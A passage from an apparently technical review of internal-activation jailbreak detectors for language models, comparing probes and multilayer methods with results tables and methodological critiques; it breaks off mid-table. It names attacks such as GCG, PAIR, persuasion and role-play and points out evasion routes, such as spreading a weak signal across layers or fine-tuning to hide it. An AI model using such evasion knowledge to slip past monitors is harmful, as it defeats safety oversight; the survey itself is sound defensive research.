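This is a difference-of-means probe with a constant of zero, except that it first scales the activation and the averages to length 1.

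The test used prompts that the protected model had handled wrongly, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. This is useful because a probe that only tracked refusal would do badly on all of them. The table gives the share of prompts that Latent Guard flagged, then the share that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

| Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG suffixes | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
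| Persuasion | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Plain harmful requests | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
| Harmless requests | 0% / 15.6% | 21.5% / 50.0% | 8.4% / 50.0% |

The last row shows false positives, so lower is better. Latent Guard does better than Llama Guard on most tests and much better on persuasion, though it still misses at least a quarter of the persuasion prompts, and in some cases more than half. It is weakest on Qwen2, where it misses nearly half of the templates and plain harmful requests.

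The false positive rates for Llama-3 and Qwen2 are consistent with samples as small as 14 and 12 prompts. At those sizes, a single prompt changes the rate by 7 or 8 percentage points. The rates also come only from harmless XSTest questions that the model had refused, so they don't measure how often Latent Guard would flag ordinary traffic.

The evidence that Latent Guard detects something other than refusal is stronger. In Llama-2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity between activations and the refusal direction is 0.57 for refused instructions and −0.14 for accepted ones.

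Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions can trigger refusals. In Llama-3, it did so for 94 percent of the instructions at the most effective layer, compared with 100 percent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama-2 and Qwen2. Information about harmfulness evidently affects whether the model refuses, at least in Llama-3, which a probe's accuracy alone couldn't have shown.

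The harmfulness signal also persisted after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to stop refusing, using 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant replies. The model began accepting other harmful instructions too, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. This is an advantage over GradSafe, whose signal may weaken along with refusal. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only one narrow form of fine-tuning, and someone who trained a model specifically to hide the signal might succeed.

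The harmfulness direction varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does, so a probe trained mostly on one category may be less sensitive to others. The training prompts should therefore cover every category the operator wants to detect.

### JBShield's two directions

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses one direction for harmful content (the "toxic concept") and another for jailbreak technique (the "jailbreak concept"). It flags a prompt only if it finds both.

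To find the toxic direction, they randomly pair harmful prompts with benign ones and subtract the last-token activations within each pair. They then use singular value decomposition to find the direction that best summarizes these differences. If most of the differences point roughly the same way, this direction is close to a difference of means. They find the jailbreak direction the same way, from pairs of jailbreak and plain harmful prompts. For each direction, they use the layer where the two activations in a pair have the lowest average cosine similarity.

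JBShield then scores a new prompt's activation e with two cosines:

toxic score = cos(e − mean benign activation, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(e − mean harmful activation, jailbreak direction)

The paper also describes a singular value decomposition of each difference, but for a single vector this only rescales it to length 1 and possibly reverses its sign. Each threshold is the value that maximizes the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate on the calibration prompts.

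Requiring both scores to be high should prevent some false alarms. A harmless request in a role-play could have a high jailbreak score, but it would be flagged only if its toxic score were high too. The same rule means that JBShield is supposed to pass plain harmful requests and leave the model to refuse them, which is risky if the model often doesn't. In tests by Qian and Sha, the undefended Mistral-7B, one of the five models on which JBShield was evaluated, gave harmful replies to 77 percent of AdvBench requests.

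The data consisted of 850 benign instructions from the Alpaca dataset, 850 harmful requests and 32,600 jailbreak prompts from nine attacks. Thirty prompts of each kind were used for calibration and the rest for testing. JBShield's average accuracy was 0.95 and its average F1 score was 0.94. When it detects a jailbreak, JBShield can also add the toxic direction to the activations and subtract the jailbreak direction. This reduced the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 percent.

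The averages hide weaker results on fluent attacks. On Mistral-7B, accuracy for PAIR prompts was 0.84 with an F1 of 0.86. If the test had equal numbers of PAIR and benign prompts, those figures imply that JBShield flagged somewhere between 20 and 40 percent of the benign ones. (This arithmetic is not in the paper.)

More calibration data didn't reliably help either. Raising the number of prompts of each kind from 10 to 50 improved accuracy from 0.55 to 0.79 on PAIR, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.81 on jailbreaks that users had shared online. A single direction may not be enough to represent attacks that work in very different ways.

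Zhang and colleagues also looked for the words in the model's vocabulary that best match each direction. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts matched "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". The jailbreak direction varied by attack. It matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for Base64.

They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content even inside jailbreaks. The words that matched the toxic directions support this for GCG and PAIR, where they included "caution" and "warning". The support is weaker for Base64, whose toxic direction matched "decode", "base", "received" and "unfortunately", and for an indirect attack called Puzzler, whose matches were mostly meaningless fragments. In these two cases, the difference between jailbreak and benign prompts probably reflects the format as much as the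 harm.

Even the clearer words are ambiguous. A model might use "disclaimer" and "caution" when replying to a harmful request, and "sure" when starting to comply with one. The directions may therefore reflect the model's upcoming reply more than the content of the prompt. This is plausible because Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal at the last token of the full prompt.

### What a probe has learned

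A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training prompts, and the groups usually differ in several ways. The table shows how four hypothetical probes, each responding to a single cue, would treat five kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Harmful content | Jailbreak style | Coming refusal | Alarming words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harmless question with alarming words | Pass | Pass | Sometimes flag | Flag |
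| Harmless request in jailbreak style | Pass | Flag | Usually pass | Pass |
| Plain harmful request | Flag | Pass | Usually flag | Usually flag |
| Successful jailbreak | Flag | Flag | Pass | Varies |

If a dataset contains only ordinary questions and successful jailbreaks, the probes for harmful content and jailbreak style both get a perfect score. Testing on held-out prompts from the same dataset doesn't distinguish the probes, because those prompts contain the same two cues. The probes give different results only on other kinds of prompt, so a probe with near-perfect accuracy on one dataset can fail badly on another.

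The three middle rows of the table are therefore the most useful controls. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call harmless questions with alarming words pseudo-malicious prompts. Their examples include "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" and a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. Harmless requests in jailbreak style test whether the probe flags people for writing fiction. Plain harmful requests test whether it detects undisguised harm, though an operator using JBShield would want a different result from one using Latent Guard.

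These controls only work if researchers report the error rate separately for each group. On a test set of 900 ordinary questions and 100 harmless role-plays, a probe that flagged every role-play and none of the ordinary questions would have an overall false positive rate of 10 percent.

Matching the prompts more closely also helps. Before training their filter, Qian and Sha had GPT-3.5 write a benign version of roughly the same length for each of 100 AdvBench requests. They plotted the final-layer activations along the two directions of greatest variance. The harmful and benign prompts separated clearly in Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral, so length can't explain the difference in those models. They didn't separate in an uncensored 30-billion-parameter model, which suggests safety training contributes to the signal.

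But a two-dimensional plot could miss a difference that a probe would find, and Kadali and Papalexakis did find separation in base models. Qian and Sha also trained the filter itself on harmful and benign prompts from different datasets, without this matching.

Another easy control is a classifier that only counts words. If it does as well as the probe on the same prompts, the test is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

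Even a probe that passed all of these tests wouldn't have detected malicious intent. A nurse and a poisoner might ask in exactly the same words which common medicines are dangerous together. The model would compute the same activations for both, so the probe would give them the same score. The labels in these datasets usually record only whether a chatbot should refuse a request.

### Separating the goal from the framing

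In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to build the distinction between content and presentation into the detector. They divide a prompt into a goal, such as cheating in an online exam, and a framing, such as a film scene in which one student explains the method to another. They want to detect attacks like PAIR, which change only the framing.

They first built a dataset called GoalFrameBench from PAIR jailbreaks and benign prompts from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt up to ten times with a new framing for the same goal, and up to ten times with a new goal in the same framing. Some prompts put a harmless goal in a framing taken from a jailbreak. One, for example, asks for a chapter of a novel in which two colleagues discuss how to get home safely after drinking. The dataset also includes the plain goals without any framing, for a total of 6,269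 prompts.

The rewriting makes some labels doubtful. One prompt labeled benign began as a request to describe how cults have indoctrinated people. GPT-4.1 rewrote it as a request for a chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies and manipulation techniques, and a cautious operator might well want to flag the rewritten prompt.

A module called ReDAct then learns to split an activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. It has a small neural network for each vector, so it isn't a linear probe, and the language model stays unchanged. Training combines several aims:

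- Prompts with the same goal should have similar goal vectors, and prompts with the same framing should have similar framing vectors.
- The two vectors for one prompt should be close to perpendicular.
- A third network should be able to reconstruct the original activation from the two vectors.

The first aim uses a contrastive loss. For a prompt with framing vector v, a partner v⁺ with the same framing and other prompts vⱼ with different framings, the loss is

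L = −ln [e^(v·v⁺/τ) / (e^(v·v⁺/τ) + Σⱼ e^(v·vⱼ/τ))]

where τ is 0.1. If the dot product is 0.6 with the partner and 0.3 with a single other prompt, the fraction is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³), or 0.95, and the loss is only 0.05. If both dot products were 0.3, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. Training on one layer of Llama-3-8B took about four hours on a single H100 GPU.

The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector and looks for framings unlike those of about 1,200 benign prompts:

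1. Subtract the benign average, then rotate and rescale the vector so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction.
2. Remove the directions that originally accounted for 80 percent of the variation among benign prompts.
3. Add up the squares of the remaining numbers.
4. Flag the prompt if the total exceeds the 95th percentile expected for benign prompts.

If only two numbers remained after step 2 and a prompt had values of 3 and 4, the sum of their squares would be 25. The 95th percentile of that sum for two such numbers is about 6, so FrameShield would flag the prompt. The threshold is meant to give a false positive rate of 5 percent, and setting it requires no jailbreak prompts.

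Farzam and colleagues compared JBShield with two versions of FrameShield on GoalFrameBench. One version uses the last layer, and the other uses whichever layer in the second half of the model best separated 125 harmful from 125 benign calibration prompts. Each cell shows accuracy, then F1.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, chosen layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
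| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield with a chosen layer is more accurate than JBShield on every model, but on Llama-3 the margin is only 0.01 and FrameShield's F1 is lower. JBShield's accuracy is far below the 0.95 it reached in its own tests, which used Alpaca instructions as the benign prompts. The drop is probably due in part to harmless requests in jailbreak framings.

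The false positive rates here are estimates that assume about half the test prompts were harmless, which fits most of these figures. On Llama-3, the last-layer version would catch about two-thirds of the harmful prompts and flag close to the intended 5 percent of harmless ones. On Llama-2, it would flag about four-fifths of the harmless prompts. Choosing a better layer would reduce this to roughly 15 percent, still well above the target.

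If a harmful and a harmless prompt in this dataset have the same framing, a vector containing only the framing would be the same for both. FrameShield can therefore tell them apart only if GPT-4.1 changed the framing along with the goal, or if the framing vector still contains information about the goal.

Farzam and colleagues' measurements support the second explanation, at least in part. In Llama-3, framing accounts for 22 percent of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal accounts for 18 percent. For Mistral, the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures, and in one the goal accounts for slightly more of this variation than framing does. Farzam and colleagues deliberately leave some overlap because they think removing it completely could discard information a detector needs. That is reasonable for detection, but it means FrameShield doesn't test framing alone.

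Its results on new subjects fit this reading. When the benign reference came from some categories of goal and the test prompts from others, accuracy with a chosen layer fell from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna-13B. It rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on Llama-3 and Mistral. A detector that relied only on framing should have been less sensitive to the change of subject.

In a second comparison, on the original PAIR prompts, FrameShield had an accuracy of 0.96 on Llama-3, compared with 0.77 for JBShield, 0.60 for Llama Guard and 0.37 for GradSafe. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the accuracy and F1 figures for Llama Guard and GradSafe are consistent with a test set containing only jailbreaks, while FrameShield's are possible only if its test set also included benign prompts. On Mistral, FrameShield's accuracy of 0.92 and F1 of 0.64 imply that about 85 percent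 of the test prompts were benign ones that it correctly passed, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of at least 0.85.

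## Detectors that follow a prompt through several layers

A probe on one layer works only if its developer picked a suitable layer. Every layer adds something to a token's activation, and a later addition can cancel an earlier one. Suppose the component of an activation that indicates harm is 0.2 at layer 5, rises to 3.0 at layer 15, and falls to 0.3 by layer 30 because later layers subtract 2.7. A probe on layer 15 would flag the prompt, but similar probes on layers 5 and 30 would miss it.

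In two studies, probes performed better on deeper layers than on early ones. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), linear probes trained on 3,600 prompts had an accuracy of 76 percent at the worst of the shallow layers and 93 percent at the best of the later ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares an early-layer probe with a mid-layer one. The early-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.866 for separating two collections of harmless prompts but only 0.643 for separating harmful prompts from benign ones, so it mostly responded to topic. The mid-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.933 for detecting harm, and it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

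Attacks also differ in which signal they suppress. Role-play tends to lower the refusal signal, but *HARC* reports that PAIR lowers the harmfulness signal instead, and that CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, lowers both. At some layers the harmfulness and refusal directions merge, so a detector at those layers couldn't tell which signal an attack had lowered.

The four detectors below read several layers. Their developers describe two of them as training-free, but all four rely on labelled prompts at some stage.

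### HiddenDetect and the vocabulary of refusal

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) looks for refusal words in the activations of models that read both images and text. A model's output matrix normally turns only the final activation into token scores. HiddenDetect also applies it to activations from earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. The resulting scores show roughly which word the model would produce next if it stopped at that layer.

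To build a list of refusal words, Jiang and colleagues collected replies to harmful prompts and picked out frequent words such as "sorry" and "unable". They then checked the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer and added any others that seemed related to refusal. The published list has 20 entries. Some, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", are typical of refusals, but others, such as "criminal", "deadly" and "conspiracy", could also describe the subject of a crime novel.

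At each layer, the detector computes

F = (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

where z is the list of token scores at the last position of the prompt, and r has a 1 for every token on the refusal list and a 0 for every other token. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "sorry", "illegal", "sure" and "the", and the first two are on the list. Scores of 3, 1, −1 and 1 give F = 4 / (√12 × √2), or 0.82. Scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1 give 0.21.

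HiddenDetect adds up F over a range of layers, with the first and last at half weight, and flags the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold. To choose the range, Jiang and colleagues averaged F at each layer over six safe prompts and over six unsafe ones, then subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one. The range runs from the first to the last layer at which this gap is larger than at the model's final layer. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, it covers layers 16 to 29.

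No step fits a classifier or changes the model, so "training-free" is accurate in a narrow sense. But the twelve labelled prompts do choose the layers, and the unsafe ones include a role-play jailbreak and image prompts in formats that reappear in the tests. An operator would also need example prompts to set the threshold, because Jiang and colleagues report only AUROCs:

| Test set | LLaVA: GradSafe | LLaVA: HiddenDetect | CogVLM: HiddenDetect | Qwen-VL: HiddenDetect |
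| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 0.714 | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | 0.831 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.889 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | 0.760 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

FigTxt contains text jailbreaks that ask for harmful instructions step by step. Half of its 300 benign prompts have the same step-by-step format, which makes the high scores on this set more convincing. The benign prompts for the two image sets, MM-SafetyBench and FigImg, are ordinary questions about pictures from MM-Vet. Many of the harmful images contain written instructions, so the detector may partly be responding to the format.

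HiddenDetect predicts harmful content, whether disguised or not, which is one of the three things "jailbreak" can mean, since its tests include the plain questions of XSTest and its labels don't record whether the model complied. Jiang and colleagues report that attacks succeed more often when the refusal signal peaks in later layers. The signal peaked later for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. The detector doesn't use the peak's position, because it sums the signal over a range of layers and the sum is nearly the same wherever in that range the peak falls.

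Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the chosen layers affect refusal. When they multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1, LLaVA refused 47 harmless queries containing alarming words, up from 33. These layers evidently influence refusal, but layers outside the range might have a similar effect, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the same test on them.

### Uncertainty along the prompt

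Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also use the logit lens, but they measure how uncertain the model is about the next token instead of looking for particular words. They turn the token scores at each position into probabilities and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If a layer gives each a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value. If it gives one token 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is

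−0.85 × ln 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.59

The detector computes this entropy at every position in the prompt, which gives one sequence per layer. For example, a five-token prompt might have entropies of 1.39, 1.10, 1.20, 0.80 and 0.59 at one layer. Three of the four steps go down, so the downward monotonicity is 0.75. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions instead. The later entropy is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8.

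Nikolenko and colleagues computed such scores at eight evenly spaced layers. A downward trend indicated harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and an upward trend indicated harm in Gemma-7B. The method trains no classifier, but it still depends on labelled data because they estimated these directions on held-out prompts, which must have had labels. They report their main results for a depth about 69 percent of the way through each model, which did best on average in their tests.

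The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the ordinary benign prompts come from UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't apply jailbreak attacks to the harmful prompts, and they state that detecting whether an attack succeeds is outside the study's scope. So the scores predict harmful content at most. The AUROCs below are averages over the three harmful collections.

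| Measure and benign prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity, ordinary | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, ordinary | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Kendall's τ, JailbreakBench | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

With the benign prompts from JailbreakBench, every average is below 0.5, so the harmless prompts tended to look more harmful than the harmful ones. One of the harmless prompts is a request for information on how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure more than its meaning, and they present the method as a diagnostic tool instead of a finished detector.

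Prompt length could explain much of this. The main text defines monotonicity as a share of steps, as in the example above, but the appendix defines it as the share of the total change in entropy that goes upward. The appendix definition fits the published examples better. For example, one prompt has a strong downward trend (τ = −0.67) but a monotonicity of only 0.30.

As an example that is not in the paper, suppose entropy falls by 4 from the start of a prompt to its end, and each step moves it up or down by an average of 1. Over 10 steps, entropy falls by a total of 7 and rises by a total of 3, so 70 percent of the movement is downward. Over 100 steps, the downward share is 52 percent. In Llama and Qwen3, a short prompt would then look more harmful than a long one with the same overall drop. AdvBench requests and JailbreakBench's benign prompts are usually one sentence long, while UltraChat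 prompts are often longer. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that length affects entropy and leave a comparison with simple length and topic classifiers to future work.

They also argue that trends are more informative than the level of uncertainty. In one comparison at the 69 percent depth, mean entropy had AUROCs between 0.617 and 0.889 across the three models, while Kendall's τ stayed between 0.793 and 0.826. But in the appendix, mean entropy at the final layer averages 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen3, not far below monotonicity's 0.941. The appendix figures may be slightly high, since none is below 0.5 even where the main text has a lower value for the same measure. Even so, the advantage of trends seems to depend on the layer.

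The highest entropy at any position in the prompt did almost as well on Llama at the first layer, with an AUROC of 0.930. The model has done very little processing by then, so the two groups of prompts probably differ in vocabulary or length.

### Patterns in hidden states and attention

Kadali and Papalexakis start from complete activations instead of the words they predict. For each layer, they stack the activations of many prompts into a three-dimensional array, whose axes are the prompt, the position of the token and the entry in the activation. They then approximate the array by 20 patterns:

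x(n, t, k) ≈ Σᵣ a(n, r) · b(t, r) · c(k, r)

Here x(n, t, k) is entry k of the activation at position t in prompt n. Each pattern r has a weight for every prompt, position and entry. If there were only one pattern, with weights of 2 for the prompt, 0.5 for the position and 3 for the entry, the approximation would be 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

This method, called CP decomposition, reduces each prompt to 20 numbers per layer, its weights a(n, 1) to a(n, 20). Kadali and Papalexakis repeat this for the outputs of the attention step and train a separate classifier for each layer and each kind of data. The classifiers need labels, so the detector requires training, even though the decomposition uses no labels and the language model stays unchanged.

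The training prompts come from a public dataset of benign and jailbreak prompts. Most of the jailbreaks assign the model a persona, set up a role-play or tell it to ignore its safety rules, and none are GCG or PAIR prompts. The classifiers therefore mainly predict whether a prompt uses a jailbreak technique. The labels don't depend on whether a particular model complied.

Kadali and Papalexakis tested eight models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, including Mamba, which has no attention step. They report consistently high F1 scores, but only in charts, and find that the two groups become separable in early layers. Prompt length could again explain part of this. The patterns have a fixed weight for each position, and the software pads shorter prompts to a common length, so a prompt's 20 numbers may reflect where its text ends.

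They also used the classifiers to interfere with jailbreaks. For a new prompt, each layer's classifier estimates the probability of a jailbreak, and the model skips the output of any layer where that probability exceeds 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been modified to stop refusing requests, so the model's own safety training would contribute little.

Skipping layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only attention outputs stopped 61 and left 92 intact. Truncated, repetitive or incoherent replies counted as successful defences, so the method may often work by breaking the model's reply. Kadali and Papalexakis don't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks produced harmful replies without the intervention, or what happens when the model skips randomly chosen layers. The test and training jailbreaks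 also came from the same collection, so they probably resemble each other closely.

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona prompts that repeated their instructions. The method reads every layer but judges each one separately, so an attack can also escape by producing a weak signal at many layers, as Kadali and Papalexakis point out. If the estimated probability is 0.6 at all 32 layers, for example, the model skips none of them.

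### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

The detector that Zhang and colleagues call Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, or MTK, does combine the layers into one score. It compares a prompt with a fixed bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The benign ones include 600 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless prompts with alarming words from OR-Bench, a dataset for testing excessive refusal. The malicious ones are harmful requests without jailbreak techniques. For each new prompt, MTK takes these steps:

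1. Read the activation at the prompt's last token in every layer.
2. At each layer, sort all 1,600 prompts in the bank by their distance from the new prompt.
3. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in this order.
4. Pass the list of averages, one per layer, to an anomaly detector.

If the ten nearest prompts at a layer are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If the 20 nearest prompts are malicious and the next ten are benign, the benign prompts' positions are 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. A harmless prompt's average should stay near 5.5 at most layers. In a plot for AutoDAN jailbreaks, the prompts were closer to the malicious group around layers 16 to 20 and moved towards the benign group after about layer 22.

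The anomaly detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each item is alone. Unusual items take fewer splits to isolate. Zhang and colleagues train the forest only on the lists from benign prompts and set the threshold to flag a chosen share of those lists.

MTK needs no jailbreak examples, which makes it easier to deploy against new attacks, but it still needs 1,600 labelled prompts and a training step to fit the forest. It also doesn't distinguish a disguised harmful request from a plain one, since both can be far from the benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues want it to flag both. They didn't test whether it can separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

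Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks, all built from AdvBench requests. The average AUROC was 0.940 on Llama-2-7B, 0.944 on Llama-3-8B, 0.953 on Mistral-7B and 0.923 on Vicuna-7B. The lowest AUROC for any one attack was 0.835. MTK caught 93 percent of GCG jailbreaks on Llama-2 at a false positive rate of 5 percent, 74 percent at 1 percent and 19 percent at 0.1 percent. The 19 percent figure matters for a large service, where flagging even 0.1 percent of harmless prompts could mean thousands of false alarms a day.

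In another test on Llama-2, MTK caught 95 percent of GCG jailbreaks and flagged 2 percent of harmless OR-Bench prompts. But a quarter of the benign bank also comes from OR-Bench, so the harmless test prompts had unusually similar neighbours in it. Zhang and colleagues also excluded any OR-Bench prompt that the model refused, arguing that no internal detector could classify it as harmless.

They state that the bank and the test prompts come from different datasets, but both draw on AdvBench. It supplied 100 of the bank's malicious prompts, as well as the requests behind all the test jailbreaks. They don't mention removing shared requests, so some jailbreaks may contain a request that is already in the bank.

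The composition and size of the bank affect the results too. On Llama-2, with benign prompts from UltraChat and malicious prompts from SafeRLHF, the AUROC was 0.818. On three attacks, the AUROC averaged 0.838 with 200 prompts of each kind, 0.938 with 800 and 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest lowered the average to 0.878 with one standard method and 0.814 with another. The default choices performed best in these comparisons. If Zhang and colleagues chose those defaults using the test attacks, the main results may overstate the detector's performance.

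MTK also works on models that read images. With 300 benign and 300 malicious image-and-text prompts in the bank, it averaged 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect averaged 0.928 and 0.878 in the same tests.

### What several layers add to one

The most useful comparison would be between the multilayer detector and a linear probe trained on the same labelled prompts, with the probe's layer chosen using separate prompts. None of the four papers includes this comparison, but some of the experiments show how much the choice of layers matters.

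Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of HiddenDetect on LLaVA. On FigImg, the AUROC was 0.830 with layers 16 to 29, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 with only the layers outside that range. Adding the uninformative layers evidently made the detector worse. Harmful and benign prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24, so a score from just one of those layers might have done about as well as the sum, but Jiang and colleagues don't report that test.

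The entropy method scores several layers separately, so each AUROC describes a single layer. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated in the middle of the model. For Llama, however, their appendix reports an AUROC for monotonicity of 0.926 to 0.947 at every layer tested from 4 to 26. The AUROC is lower at the first layer (0.577) and the last (0.865), so an operator could choose almost any layer in between. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a combined score and a comparison with hidden-state probes to future work.

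The classifiers of Kadali and Papalexakis turn out to be linear probes themselves. For a new prompt with activation x, the method computes the 20 numbers z = Cᵀx, where the columns of C are the patterns' weights for the entries of the activation. If the classifier is a logistic regression, its score is

σ(w · z + b) = σ((Cw) · x + b)

This is a linear probe with weights Cw. (The rearrangement is not in the paper.) The decomposition limits the probe to combinations of 20 directions, which could reduce overfitting but could also discard useful information. Kadali and Papalexakis don't compare it with an unrestricted probe.

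Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on one layer, arguing that the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts. In their tests on Llama-2 and Llama-3, MTK did better with layers 16 to 31 than with layers 0 to 15, and best with all of them. But layers 16 to 31 alone did almost as well, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test single layers. They compared MTK with some detectors that read one layer, but those also differ from MTK in their features and training data.

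MTK also probably doesn't detect movement through the layers. An isolation forest treats the averages from different layers as separate measurements and doesn't use their order, so shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would leave the detector essentially unchanged. It can detect an unusually high average at layer 18, but it doesn't directly measure how the average changed from layer 17.

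## Comparisons on common prompts and tests on unfamiliar ones

An operator can't tell which detector is best from the developers' own figures, because their tests have so little in common. Gradient Cuff's 88.3 percent on LLaMA-2 is a detection rate that includes the model's own refusals. GradSafe's 0.936 is an AUPRC on plainly worded questions. The Hidden State Filter's near-zero figures are attack success rates, and HiddenDetect's scores are AUROCs. The labels also differ, since GradSafe and HiddenDetect are designed to detect harmful content, while Kadali and Papalexakis trained their classifiers to recognize jailbreak techniques.

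Hu and colleagues tested both Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter on Vicuna, but they used different sets of attacks and different ways of judging the replies, so the two papers' results can't be compared directly.

### Four detectors on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues, who developed a competing detector called MTK, compared Gradient Cuff, GradSafe, the Hidden State Filter and HiddenDetect on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested SelfDefend, which has a second language model judge the intent behind a prompt. They built jailbreaks from AdvBench requests using ten attacks. These included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, persuasion, translation into Zulu, and SAA, which finds an adversarial suffix by random search. The benign prompts were harmless ones from ToxicChat and alarming-sounding ones from OR-Bench. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten attacks.

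| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| Hidden State Filter | 0.720 | 0.631 | 0.808 | 0.710 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

None of the four older internal detectors does well on every model. GradSafe is the best of them on Llama-2, the model its inventors used, but worse than random guessing on Mistral and Vicuna. Those two models refuse less readily than Llama-2, which is consistent with the idea that GradSafe detects a refusal that "Sure" would have to overcome. The Hidden State Filter, which had AUROCs above 0.998 in Qian and Sha's tests, reaches at most 0.808 here. SelfDefend, which doesn't use the protected model's gradients or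 activations, beats all four on every model except Vicuna.

The averages also hide some near-complete reversals. Against SAA, GradSafe's AUROC was 0.886 on Llama-2 but between 0.012 and 0.065 on the other models, where it nearly always scored jailbreaks as safer than harmless prompts. GradSafe's dependence on refusal could again be the cause, though it doesn't explain why Llama-2 was different. The Hidden State Filter's AUROC against SAA was 0.002 on Llama-3 but 0.976 on Vicuna. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the right direction depends on the model and the attack.

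MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, but Zhang and colleagues were testing their own detector, and its reference bank shares sources with the test prompts. Researchers may tune other people's detectors less carefully than their own, so the older detectors might do better if their developers tuned them. Farzam and colleagues also had a rival detector to promote, so the low accuracy they measured for JBShield might reflect less careful tuning too.

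### One threshold, two kinds of benign prompt

An AUROC doesn't show how a detector performs once an operator has fixed its threshold, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test, using GCG jailbreaks. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of 200 ordinary prompts from the Dolly collection. They then measured how many jailbreaks, new ordinary prompts and OR-Bench prompts each detector flagged.

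| Detector | GCG jailbreaks flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
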